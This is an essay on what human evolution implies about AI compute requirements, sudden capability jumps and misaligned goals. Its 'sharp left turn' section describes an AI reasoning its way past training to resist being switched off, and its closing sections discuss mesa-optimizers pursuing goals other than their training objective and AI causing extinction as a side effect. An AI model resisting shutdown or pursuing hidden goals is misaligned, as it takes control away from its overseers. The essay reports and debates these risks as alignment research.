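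Crows and octopuses may also have a kind of intelligence that evolution couldn't easily have extended to the human level, just as engineers can't turn a chess program that beats any human player into a scientist by improving its chess. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, so there is no second example to show that the step from animals like these was easy. Its single appearance isn't strong evidence that the step was hard, though, since the first species to build a civilisation may well prevent others from doing the same. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from animals like crows and chimpanzees was a very lucky one, or the common ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend.

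### What the dates can tell us

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the oceans will probably evaporate in a little over a billion years as the sun grows brighter. Intelligence therefore evolved fairly late in the time available.

The physicist Brandon Carter took this as a sign that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear early, and ours didn't. So it is probably much longer, and most planets never produce intelligence. The argument depends on the assumption that the typical time could be almost anything, which Carter made because biologists couldn't estimate the time directly.

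The same dates also count against some of the most pessimistic hypotheses. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the hardest would take 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed are lucky with all the hard locks. They spend roughly the same time on each, typically 0.2 to 0.3 hours, and tend to have about that much time left at the end. This would be true even if one of the locks normally took a million years.

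Evolution may have had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. If there were n of them, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that produce intelligence within 5.6 billion years, the share that do so within 4.5 billion, as Earth did, is therefore (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, or about 0.8ⁿ. That share is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, and less than one in a billion with a hundred. Since intelligence arose this early on Earth, its evolution probably didn't require hundreds of hard steps.

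This calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates. Probably at most one hard step separates us from a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was completed recently. The other six would be scattered over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%.

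Hard steps in evolution before the first neurons needn't worry engineers, who don't have to invent the cell. The possibility that neurons arose by luck would once have been a more serious concern, but artificial networks made of much simpler units can now write essays and software. The most important remaining doubt is whether the step from clever animals to humans was extraordinarily lucky. Neither the timing of evolutionary events nor the intelligence of octopuses can rule that out, so the performance of actual machines is better evidence about this step than the fossil record.

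### Counting evolution's operations

The brute-force argument requires an estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom base on the number of neurons. They allow for 10²⁵ in the world at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and say that a very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second. Running this model for every neuron over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

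Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model is. The bottom of the range looks too low. Even at one operation per neuron per second, the least their inputs allow, the computer would need to run at 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶, and they concluded that a century of continued progress in chips wouldn't close the gap. Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

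The best-known estimate of this kind is the "evolution anchor" in a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who wanted to know when AI would transform the world. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, and the evolution anchor was the largest. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation, which takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal:

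- About 10²¹ such animals are alive at any time.
- Each one's nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second, so together they perform 10²⁵.
- Evolution has been running since the first neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds.
- The total is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

The worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would add up to only 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

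Cotra's multiplication is right, though she rounds the time down. The 600 million years since the first neurons are about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and a billion years are 3.2 × 10¹⁶, so the total should be 2 or 3 × 10⁴¹. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows the number of nematodes to within a factor of ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times what her inputs produce but close to Shulman and Bostrom's result. The distance between the two estimates is a fair measure of how uncertain the quantity is. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were still very much in flux.

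This sum may also be the wrong quantity, because most of the worms were never our ancestors. For the last few hundred million years our ancestors were fish, reptiles and mammals, which were far less numerous, so the sum includes much evolution that contributed nothing to the human brain.

Other omissions make the figure too small. Sempere objects that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a million operations per second, the total would rise a hundredfold, to 10⁴³. One reply in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* is that fairly simple games might replace a realistic world, if the system played them for long enough. Shulman and Bostrom also think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.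 One run of evolution also wouldn't be enough if Earth was lucky to produce intelligence. If one planet in a thousand does, the expected total is a thousand times larger.

### An upper bound, and a loose one

The largest published estimate for training an AI model, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach it in about 20 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports slower growth in computing power, 3.6-fold a year, but adds a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. At that combined rate, training runs would reach the equivalent of the anchor in about 14 years. Neither rate is likely to last that long, because training would require an impossible amount of money and electricity well before then.

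The evolution anchor can't be a requirement for human-level AI. If it were, human-level AI would be decades away at best. The anchor assigns evolution 10²⁵ operations per second, so 5 × 10²⁶ operations equal 50 seconds of evolution. After that many operations, a system that had to repeat evolution's work would be no further along than the earliest animals with neurons.

The systems of 2026 are well past that. METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and the newest models may have taken much more than Grok 4. But even a hundred times Grok 4's computation would equal less than an hour and a half of evolution's.

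Engineers can take this short cut partly because gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight, while natural selection acts only on differences in how many offspring animals leave. Engineers also train their models on writing produced by evolved human brains, whereas evolution began without any examples of intelligence. The success of these models is therefore good evidence that we needn't repeat evolution, but weaker evidence that we could have built intelligence without any examples of it.

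Used as an upper bound, the anchor implies only that this much computation should be enough if all else fails. Cotra used it in roughly this way. She thought there was a 90% chance that this much computation or less would suffice with the methods of 2020, and only a 10% chance that the anchor itself was the best guide. Even this weaker claim depends on whether Earth was unusually lucky and whether an environment that takes little computation to run would be good enough. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the bound may be far too low.

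At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 32. Grok 4's training used about 500 times that, but the resulting model still can't do everything an adult can. The two biological figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so knowing that the computation needed probably lies between them doesn't help much in predicting when such a machine will be built.

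### Do the limits of brains apply to machines?

Some writers draw the opposite lesson from biology. Brains evolved over a very long time and still involve compromises, so machines may need the same ones. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that no mind can excel at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He also suggests that humans may already be near the maximum, asking, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel agrees that improving one mental ability tends to impair others. He points to savants, who have one extraordinary talent and serious difficulties elsewhere.

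*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that most of the known limits on human thought come from our biology. The three answers to the evolutionary optimality challenge are a good way to check this. They were meant for people, but we can also ask why evolution never produced a mind with a given machine's abilities, and whether the reason applies to chips.

The trade-offs that shaped the brain are often different for machines. The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts, which a forager had to get from food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its size isn't limited by the need to fit through a pelvis at birth. Electricity costs money and chips get hot, so machines still face a trade-off between power and performance, but they can use far more power than a brain can.

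Other limits on brains exist because selection couldn't replace fibres of fat and protein with glass or silicon. A signal travels along the fastest nerve fibres at about 100 metres per second, so it takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In the same time, light in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres. Neurons also can't shrink much further, because the channels that control their electrical activity open at random and would make very thin fibres fire by mistake. Chips have a minimum size too, but there is no reason for that to limit machines to the human level.

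Value discordance, the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what designers want, also matters. Selection favoured people who found mates and got on with their neighbours, and being likeable may often have helped them more than being right. A company that wants a machine to prove theorems does not need to trade accuracy for likeability, although it will make other compromises if it trains the machine to please customers.

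Limits that come from mathematics or physics, by contrast, apply to any mind. One is that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose we have to predict the third of three coin flips from the first two. Of the eight possible sequences, the rule "the third will match the second" is right for four, and the opposite rule is right for the other four.

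But the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, whereas real-world problems share patterns, such as objects persisting and causes having regular effects. A method that exploits these patterns can beat one that doesn't on nearly every problem anyone cares about. People outperform mice on a very wide range of tasks without violating the theorem. IQ tests also show that people's mental abilities generally don't come at each other's expense.

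Some trade-offs in thinking probably apply to machines too, such as the one between sticking with an idea and looking for new ones. A machine may be able to handle this more flexibly than a person, for instance by running many copies with different settings and comparing their results. Kelly is right that a specialist can beat a generalist in the specialist's own field. A dedicated chess program plays better than a general language model, but the general model can use the chess program. Neither trade-off is a reason to think that the best possible generalist is about as capable as a human. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considers it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the limits of what is physically possible.

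The limits that bind machines can be severe. In the knapsack trial of stimulants, volunteers chose among at most 12 items, which allows 4,096 combinations. Each further item doubles the number. A computer that could check a million times as many combinations as another could handle only about 20 more items by trying them all, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Clever methods do much better on many problems, but for some, nobody has found a method that avoids this exponential growth, and most mathematicians suspect that none exists. Kelly adds that progress depends on more than intelligence. A machine might design a better weight-loss drug in an afternoon, but it would still take 80 weeks to find out what the drug does to people over that period.

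## Does the human leap in capability predict a leap in AI?

If machines can go far beyond human ability, they might get there gradually or suddenly. People who expect a sudden jump often point to our own species. Humans 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do now, but they lived by foraging with stone tools. Natural selection had little time to change them over the next 4,000 or so generations, yet they landed on the Moon. If AI systems develop in a similar way, their abilities might rise sharply before their developers could respond.

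To judge this argument, we have to decide which part of AI development plays the role of natural selection.

### Two ways to match evolution with AI

Evolution and AI development each have an outer process that shapes a learner and an inner process, the thinking or learning that the learner then does. Many writers compare gradient descent to selection, and the trained model to the brain, because selection shaped brains and gradient descent shapes a network by adjusting its weights. But gradient descent also resembles a child's learning, which changes the connections between brain cells. In that comparison, training corresponds to growing up, and selection corresponds to the developers' search for a better design.

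| In evolution | Selection as training | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for better architectures and settings |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| A lifetime's learning | What a finished model picks up while it works | Training |
| An adult's thought and behaviour | What the model then does | What the trained model does |
| Culture building up over generations | Notes and records that models leave for one another | Discoveries that AI systems build on without people's help |

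If natural selection corresponds to training, a leap like the human one would happen in a model that was already trained, with little further change to its weights. If the genome corresponds to code, the leap would come when trained systems kept learning and began to build on their own discoveries.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for the genome-as-code view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Byrnes objects to the forecast that developers will run an automated search, that the search will do most of the design work, and that it will find a program that is generally intelligent even after the search stops. He thinks any two of these could happen together, but probably not all three.

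One of his reasons is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of that could encode knowledge. People must therefore learn nearly everything they know during their lives. Similarly, a neural network starts with random weights and acquires its knowledge through training.

He also thinks automated search is the wrong tool for inventing a learning algorithm. It works well for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, but they rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them.

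A slow inner learner limits the outer search, which has to wait for it to finish at each step. If an early machine needed a month to acquire common sense, the search could take only 120 steps in ten years. Choosing the better of two designs at each step would gain 120 bits of information, and choosing the best of 1,000 designs running in parallel would gain about 1,200. That is enough to tune a human-written design, but hardly enough to invent a complicated one from scratch.

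Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that John Co-Reyes and colleagues used an evolutionary search in 2021 to find new learning rules. Byrnes replied that this search added at most 104 bits to thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure the options included a rule they already knew was good.

Others pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could read a few examples of an unfamiliar task and do the task with no change to its weights. Gradient descent had therefore produced a way of learning that nobody had designed, much as natural selection did. Byrnes answered that such learning is limited. Someone who has never seen a banana hat will understand one at a glance by combining two familiar ideas, but nobody can learn linear algebra without lasting changes to the brain. His critics replied that a model could store new ideas in an external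 memory, and that developers could update its weights every few days.

The critics' position has held up well. METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a finished model can build on its own intermediate results for far longer than GPT-3 could. But Byrnes was right that people would keep designing the learning algorithms. Training gives a model knowledge, as childhood does for a person, but it also produces an ability to learn that nobody designed, as natural selection did in humans. Neither column of the table fits perfectly, so an argument from evolution must either hold for both columns or defend choosing one.

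### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives the best-known argument that AI will repeat the human leap. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour breaks down. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

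1. Selection favoured apes that survived and bred, and their descendants turned out to be good at things selection had never rewarded, such as building rockets.
2. They could do this because general skill at thinking carries over to new problems.
3. Training on many tasks will eventually give an AI system the same kind of general skill.
4. Its abilities will then jump in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering.
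5. Nothing comparable will carry its good behaviour into those fields.

Soares defends the last step by contrasting skills with goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. But a good thinker can pursue almost any goal, so learning to think well does not move a system towards the goals its developers wanted. It also gives the system reasons to resist them. Suppose developers have trained a system to let certain characters remove it from video games, hoping it will also let people switch it off. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal, so once the system can reason well about its situation, it may override that training.

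Soares isn't predicting that an AI system must redesign itself. People can't redesign their own brains, yet they surpassed the other animals. He points to measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight, which all rose abruptly after humans began building machines.

Soares also concedes that his view is hard to test in advance. He wouldn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, since he expects good behaviour to last until the jump in capability. His case therefore depends more on the human precedent, the one example in which the jump has already happened. He mentions the objection that culture, rather than something general about intelligence, gave humans their advantage, but he doesn't answer it.

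### Pope's explanation: learning that no longer died

The AI researcher Quintin Pope develops that objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He begins with an animal that has no culture. Each generation learns a great deal, but the results of those billions of steps of learning are lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which selection has changed slightly.

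Culture lets people pass on what they learn. A woman who works out how to remove the poison from a root can teach her daughter, who can then spend her own life learning something else. If each generation adds to what it received, knowledge builds up at a pace set by how fast brains learn rather than how fast genes evolve.

Pope estimates the difference as follows:

- Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, each a small change in response to experience.
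- Twenty years are about 630 million seconds, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation.
- Evolution makes one update in the same time, by changing how common different genes are.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates to one.

He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, which would be enough to explain the human leap. On this account, brains had been improving steadily, but the improvement made little difference until people could pass on what they had learned.

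He argues that AI developers have no such reserve, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of spending nearly all of it on learners that they then delete. They start each new model from scratch, but the new run is usually so much larger that the discarded work matters little. If every run uses five times as much computation as the last, then reusing all the earlier runs perfectly would add 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on, which comes to 25%. Even if runs only doubled in size, the gain would be 100%, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

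Training methods with an inner and an outer loop also show little sign of a huge reserve. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got nearly the same performance.

He says that to repeat evolution's leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include what people want, give it about a billion times as much computation as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but this is no evidence that other manufacturers' cars will.

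### Are the two kinds of update comparable?

Pope counts updates, but a count doesn't show how much each update achieves. An update by selection draws on the lives and deaths of thousands of animals and changes the frequencies of many gene variants at once, while a brain update may record only where someone left a bowl. Pope thinks brain updates are probably more effective, but he doesn't measure the effect of either kind.

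One way to compare learning with natural selection is to count the bits of information each adds. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people add about two bits a second to their long-term memory. At that rate, twenty years of learning would add 1.26 billion bits, ignoring sleep and later forgetting. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation to a lineage's genome. One ten-thousandth of the twenty years of learning would be 126,000 bits, or about 430,000 times what selection adds in a generation.

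This is surprisingly close to Pope's figure, but not all bits are equally useful. A cousin's birthday takes up as much memory as a step in making fire but is less useful. A bit in the genome may improve a learning ability that every descendant will use. Since most people in a band learn much the same things, a hundred learners don't add a hundred times as much to its culture as one learner does.

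The qualitative conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off. If a brain update were worth only a thousandth of an evolutionary one, culture would still be about 100 times faster than evolution. The share passed on is also a guess, but culture would keep some advantage until that share fell to about one part in a billion.

A bigger problem is that culture alone didn't produce rapid progress in chimpanzees or early humans. Chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts, and early humans made broadly similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. So passing on some knowledge isn't enough, and the stock of knowledge has to be able to keep growing. Suppose a band can retain only 100 techniques, and each generation invents five and forgets five. It will always have 100, however quickly its members learn. The total will grow only if something lets people retain more, such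 as richer language, larger groups that trade with one another, or writing.

Pope's explanation is consistent with this, since he attributes the leap to accumulation. But we still don't know what made open-ended accumulation possible. If a modest improvement in brains was responsible, a modest improvement in a learner can sometimes have enormous effects, which is close to what Soares believes.

### How strong is the human precedent?

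Pope explained his disagreement with Soares in terms of probability in a long reply to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised him in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). Pope takes Soares to believe that the human leap was nearly certain if capable learners have a general tendency to leap, and very unlikely if they don't. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because evolution had been wasting so much learning.

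Suppose we initially give the general tendency a 20% chance. If the human leap had only a 5% chance of happening without it, learning of the leap raises the tendency's probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. If the leap was certain to happen anyway, the probability stays at 20%. Suppose instead that Pope's explanation has a 50% chance of being right. The chance of a human leap without a general tendency is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, and the tendency's probability rises to only 32%. Even someone who only half believes the explanation should therefore give up most of the confidence that the human leap seemed to add.

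Mowshowitz objects that the human leap must be some evidence for a leap in AI. If civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, we would surely be less worried about sudden jumps in AI, so the fast rise we see should make us more worried. Pope replies that a slow rise is almost impossible on his understanding of how learners gain abilities. Both can be right, because the leap can be evidence but too weak to matter. If it had a 99% chance of happening without any general tendency towards leaps, seeing it raises the probability of such a tendency from 20% to only 20.2%.

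Mowshowitz also rejects the lesson of the exploding cars. He argues that if a company that fitted its cars with landmines had come to dominate the market, we would have learned something worrying about companies. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't restore the argument from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and no means of detecting wasted learning, whereas a company loses money when it wastes computation and employs people to notice the waste.

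### Could AI systems open a similar channel?

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but still expects AI to make a similar leap in capability. He argues that people advance by generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building on those indefinitely. The same method works in physics and biotechnology because experiments in both fields can show that an idea is wrong. In January 2025, he judged that existing AI systems did not use this method to any appreciable degree, but he expects future systems to use it fully.

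Byrnes also denies that the human leap was a single release of stored-up potential. He imagines a designer, Ev, who made humans 100,000 years ago and has just returned. Their way of life astonishes her, and Byrnes is confident that it would astonish her even more after another 100,000 years. If accumulation keeps producing surprises, then opening the channel only starts the process. He would bet that AI will cross this threshold gradually rather than in a single training run.

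Byrnes had raised the same point in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new information. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also kept improving without new data from people. The language models of the time couldn't do anything comparable.

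Pope's reply to Mowshowitz explains when such self-teaching works. A model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and developers train the model on those and repeat the process. The results depend on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts. With 20 attempts and a perfect checker, it will find a solution 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so developers will have plenty of correct solutions for training. But if the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, only 69% of the accepted answers will be right (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)), and the model will learn from the mistakes too. Chess has a perfect checker because the rules determine who won, and a computer can verify a formal proof, but no quick test shows which of two military strategies is better.

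This is a reason to expect leaps in some subjects before others. A system might improve quickly in mathematics but more slowly in biology, where it would have to wait for experiments. The same point is a weaker reason to expect slow progress overall, since human scientists face the same shortage of quick tests and have accumulated knowledge anyway.

Some of what AI systems learn is still lost, much as an animal's learning was. When a model works out how to fix an unfamiliar piece of software, it may lose the lesson when the task ends. Lasting memory, or a shared record that thousands of copies could read and add to, would preserve it. But the gain would probably be much smaller than evolution's. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computation to run its models as to train them, and every operation produces the same amount of learning. Keeping all the lessons would then multiply the total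 learning by 11. That would be a huge improvement by industry standards, but far below Pope's factor of 100,000.

Developers can also copy an AI model's weights exactly, so a new copy starts with everything the original learned. People have never been able to pass on knowledge this way, and need about twenty years of childhood instead. Pope can argue that the bottleneck that held back our ancestors is already gone for AI, so removing it can't cause a future leap. But Byrnes can argue that once one system learns to make discoveries on its own, every copy can have that ability the same day.

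One commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether the long written reasoning that newer models produce before answering had brought back evolution's structure, with much inner work for each outer step. Another pointed out that training can adjust the weights in response to the reasoning itself, whereas selection can't encode an animal's experiences in its offspring's genes, and that a model, unlike a newborn animal, begins each new problem with all the knowledge from its training.

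### Fast progress by other routes

AI could still advance very fast even if the evolutionary argument is wrong, and Pope describes two ways this could happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own new training data. To get better at bioengineering, for example, a system might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists.

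Mowshowitz thinks these two routes resemble what humans did, since people also work out how to teach one another and prepare lessons for their children. Pope thinks the search for data moderately resembles what humans did, but AI research does so only a little, because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand, because researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

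He also distinguishes fast progress from a sharp left turn, which requires good behaviour to break down at the same time. To see whether it would, he lists eight methods for making AI systems behave well or checking that they do, and eleven recent technical advances, such as a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. He generally doesn't expect the advances to ruin the methods, even though their developers weren't trying to avoid this. The main exception is methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He suggests that researchers pair advances with methods at random and measure how much each advance interferes with its paired method.

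That experiment would be useful, but its results would mostly concern modest advances. Mowshowitz expects a large enough increase in ability to defeat every known method, and eleven small steps can't rule that out. People draw a different lesson from evolution on the separate question of whether a system had the intended goals in the first place.

### What the measurements show

If AI were going through a leap like ours, it might show up in test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has held fairly steady, at roughly 15 points a year.

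So far, these figures show nothing like the change of pace that culture brought. But Soares predicts a jump at some threshold, and he too would expect steady progress before it. The index is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether a ten-point gain near the top changes what AI can do in the world more than a ten-point gain lower down.

Figures on AI's part in AI research are more useful for forecasting than the analogy, and make it largely unnecessary, because they measure the feedback that might cause a leap. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so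 they warrant some caution. Even so, the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

Both things can be true. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The work would take 74% as long, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Writing code is also only part of research, so 80% of the code could be a much smaller share of the research.

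On the same assumptions, research would move at ten times its original pace when AI did 90% of the work, and at a hundred times when it did 99%. A steady rise in AI's share could therefore produce a sudden acceleration near the end, and this argument doesn't rely on human evolution. In practice, research also has to wait for experiments and chips, which would limit the acceleration even if AI did all the thinking.

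Whether the acceleration would sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose one major advance takes 12 months, and each advance improves the AI researchers enough to cut the time for the next by 20%. The following advances would take 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on, and any number of them would fit within five years (12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months). But if each advance were also 25% harder than the one before, the two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and every advance would take 12 months. Researchers can estimate both numbers from the records of AI companies, and those estimates would be better evidence about the next few years of AI progress than what happened to humans over the last 100,000 years.

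## Does human evolution show that AI will have the wrong goals?

However fast AI improves, a lot depends on what the improved systems will try to do. The best-known argument that they will try to do the wrong things also starts from human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who spread their genes.
2. The minds it produced don't aim at spreading genes. When contraception let people have sex without having children, they used it.
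3. Developers make AI by a similar process, which keeps whatever scores well on a training objective.
4. So a capable AI system will not aim at its training objective.

The conclusion describes inner misalignment, in which a system scores well on its training objective but has different goals.

### From analogy to forecast

Yudkowsky was already using the first half of this argument in 2007, in an essay collected on Read the Sequences. He imagines beings who care only about their genes. They eat because they have worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they ignore sweets that would harm them. Their grandmothers babysit until they consume more than they contribute, and then kill themselves. People are not like this, because selection gave us many separate desires instead of one overriding aim.

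*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to machine learning. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it was one. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, and sometimes it may produce a network that does its own searching with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". It compares evolution to the training algorithm, and a human brain that makes plans to the mesa-optimizer.

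Their example of how the two objectives could differ is a program that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so a program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. If we then put the program in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skillfully to the furniture instead of the door. Developers also face the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what they want.

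Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny. They call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw on evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their core argument, as Robin Hanson summarises it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. Someone who knew only that our ancestors needed calories would have had trouble predicting that people would like sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. By the same argument, we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a system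 would probably pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

The same example supports two very different claims. The weak claim is that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, which a single case is enough to prove. The strong claim is that AI training will have this result and that the difference will be disastrous.

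A single case is poor evidence for the strong form. Suppose we treat every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely for how often such processes produce minds with the wrong goals. We would then expect failure half the time, and two-thirds of the time after seeing one failure. But applying this to AI assumes that AI training is the same kind of process as evolution. If we give that only a 10% chance, and think evolution is otherwise uninformative, our estimate rises from 50% to about 52% (0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2). The strong form therefore depends on how alike the two processes are and on what happened in the human case.

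### Did selection have a goal to miss?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that the usual story misdescribes evolution. Fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a target that selection steers towards, and what selection favours can reverse. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and they spread by poisoning bacteria that have neither. Once most of the population has the antidote, the toxin is useless, so bacteria that make only the antidote save energy and spread. When the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria with neither take over. By contrast, DeepMind rewarded its program AlphaGo for winning at the board game Go throughout its training.

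On this view, people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they can't have abandoned it. They have a mixture of desires that were useful at various times, and mostly still act on them.

The objection is right that evolution has no goal, but the first premise doesn't need one. We can say instead that variants which left more copies became more common, and compare fitness with the loss in AI training, which is a number and has no goal either. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts this version of the premise.

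Some of Sotala's critics also replied that the argument needs only abstract desires, which don't specify how they should be satisfied. Curiosity once led people to test which plants were edible, and it now leads them to build rockets. A system with such desires can start behaving in completely new ways when its circumstances change. Sotala answered that our ancestors would still have understood the motives. If we had told them about sorcerers who had destroyed a disease forever, they would probably have cheered. He thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI system extended its values to new situations in this way.

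This is a good answer to anyone who pictures human values changing suddenly. But it shows only that our desires have stayed much the same, not that they ever matched what selection favoured. A system that had the wrong goal from the start and kept it would also pass Sotala's test.

### Have humans failed by evolution's standard?

The second premise is that people don't aim at spreading their genes. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, thinks it matters more that they spread them so well anyway. There are about eight billion people and fewer than half a million chimpanzees. He measures alignment with evolution by the success of the species, and by that measure humans are one of evolution's greatest achievements. He argues that if AI were only as misaligned with us as our brains are with our genes, it would give us far more of what we want.

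In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people compete for promotions and university places but not for the chance to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Few tyrants have used their power to have thousands of children. Sperm donation does give some men the opportunity to have hundreds. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating, but almost nobody envies him. Soares has also asked whether we would agree to die now if something made from our atoms would then spread our genes as widely as possible, an offer that someone who cared only about their genes would accept.

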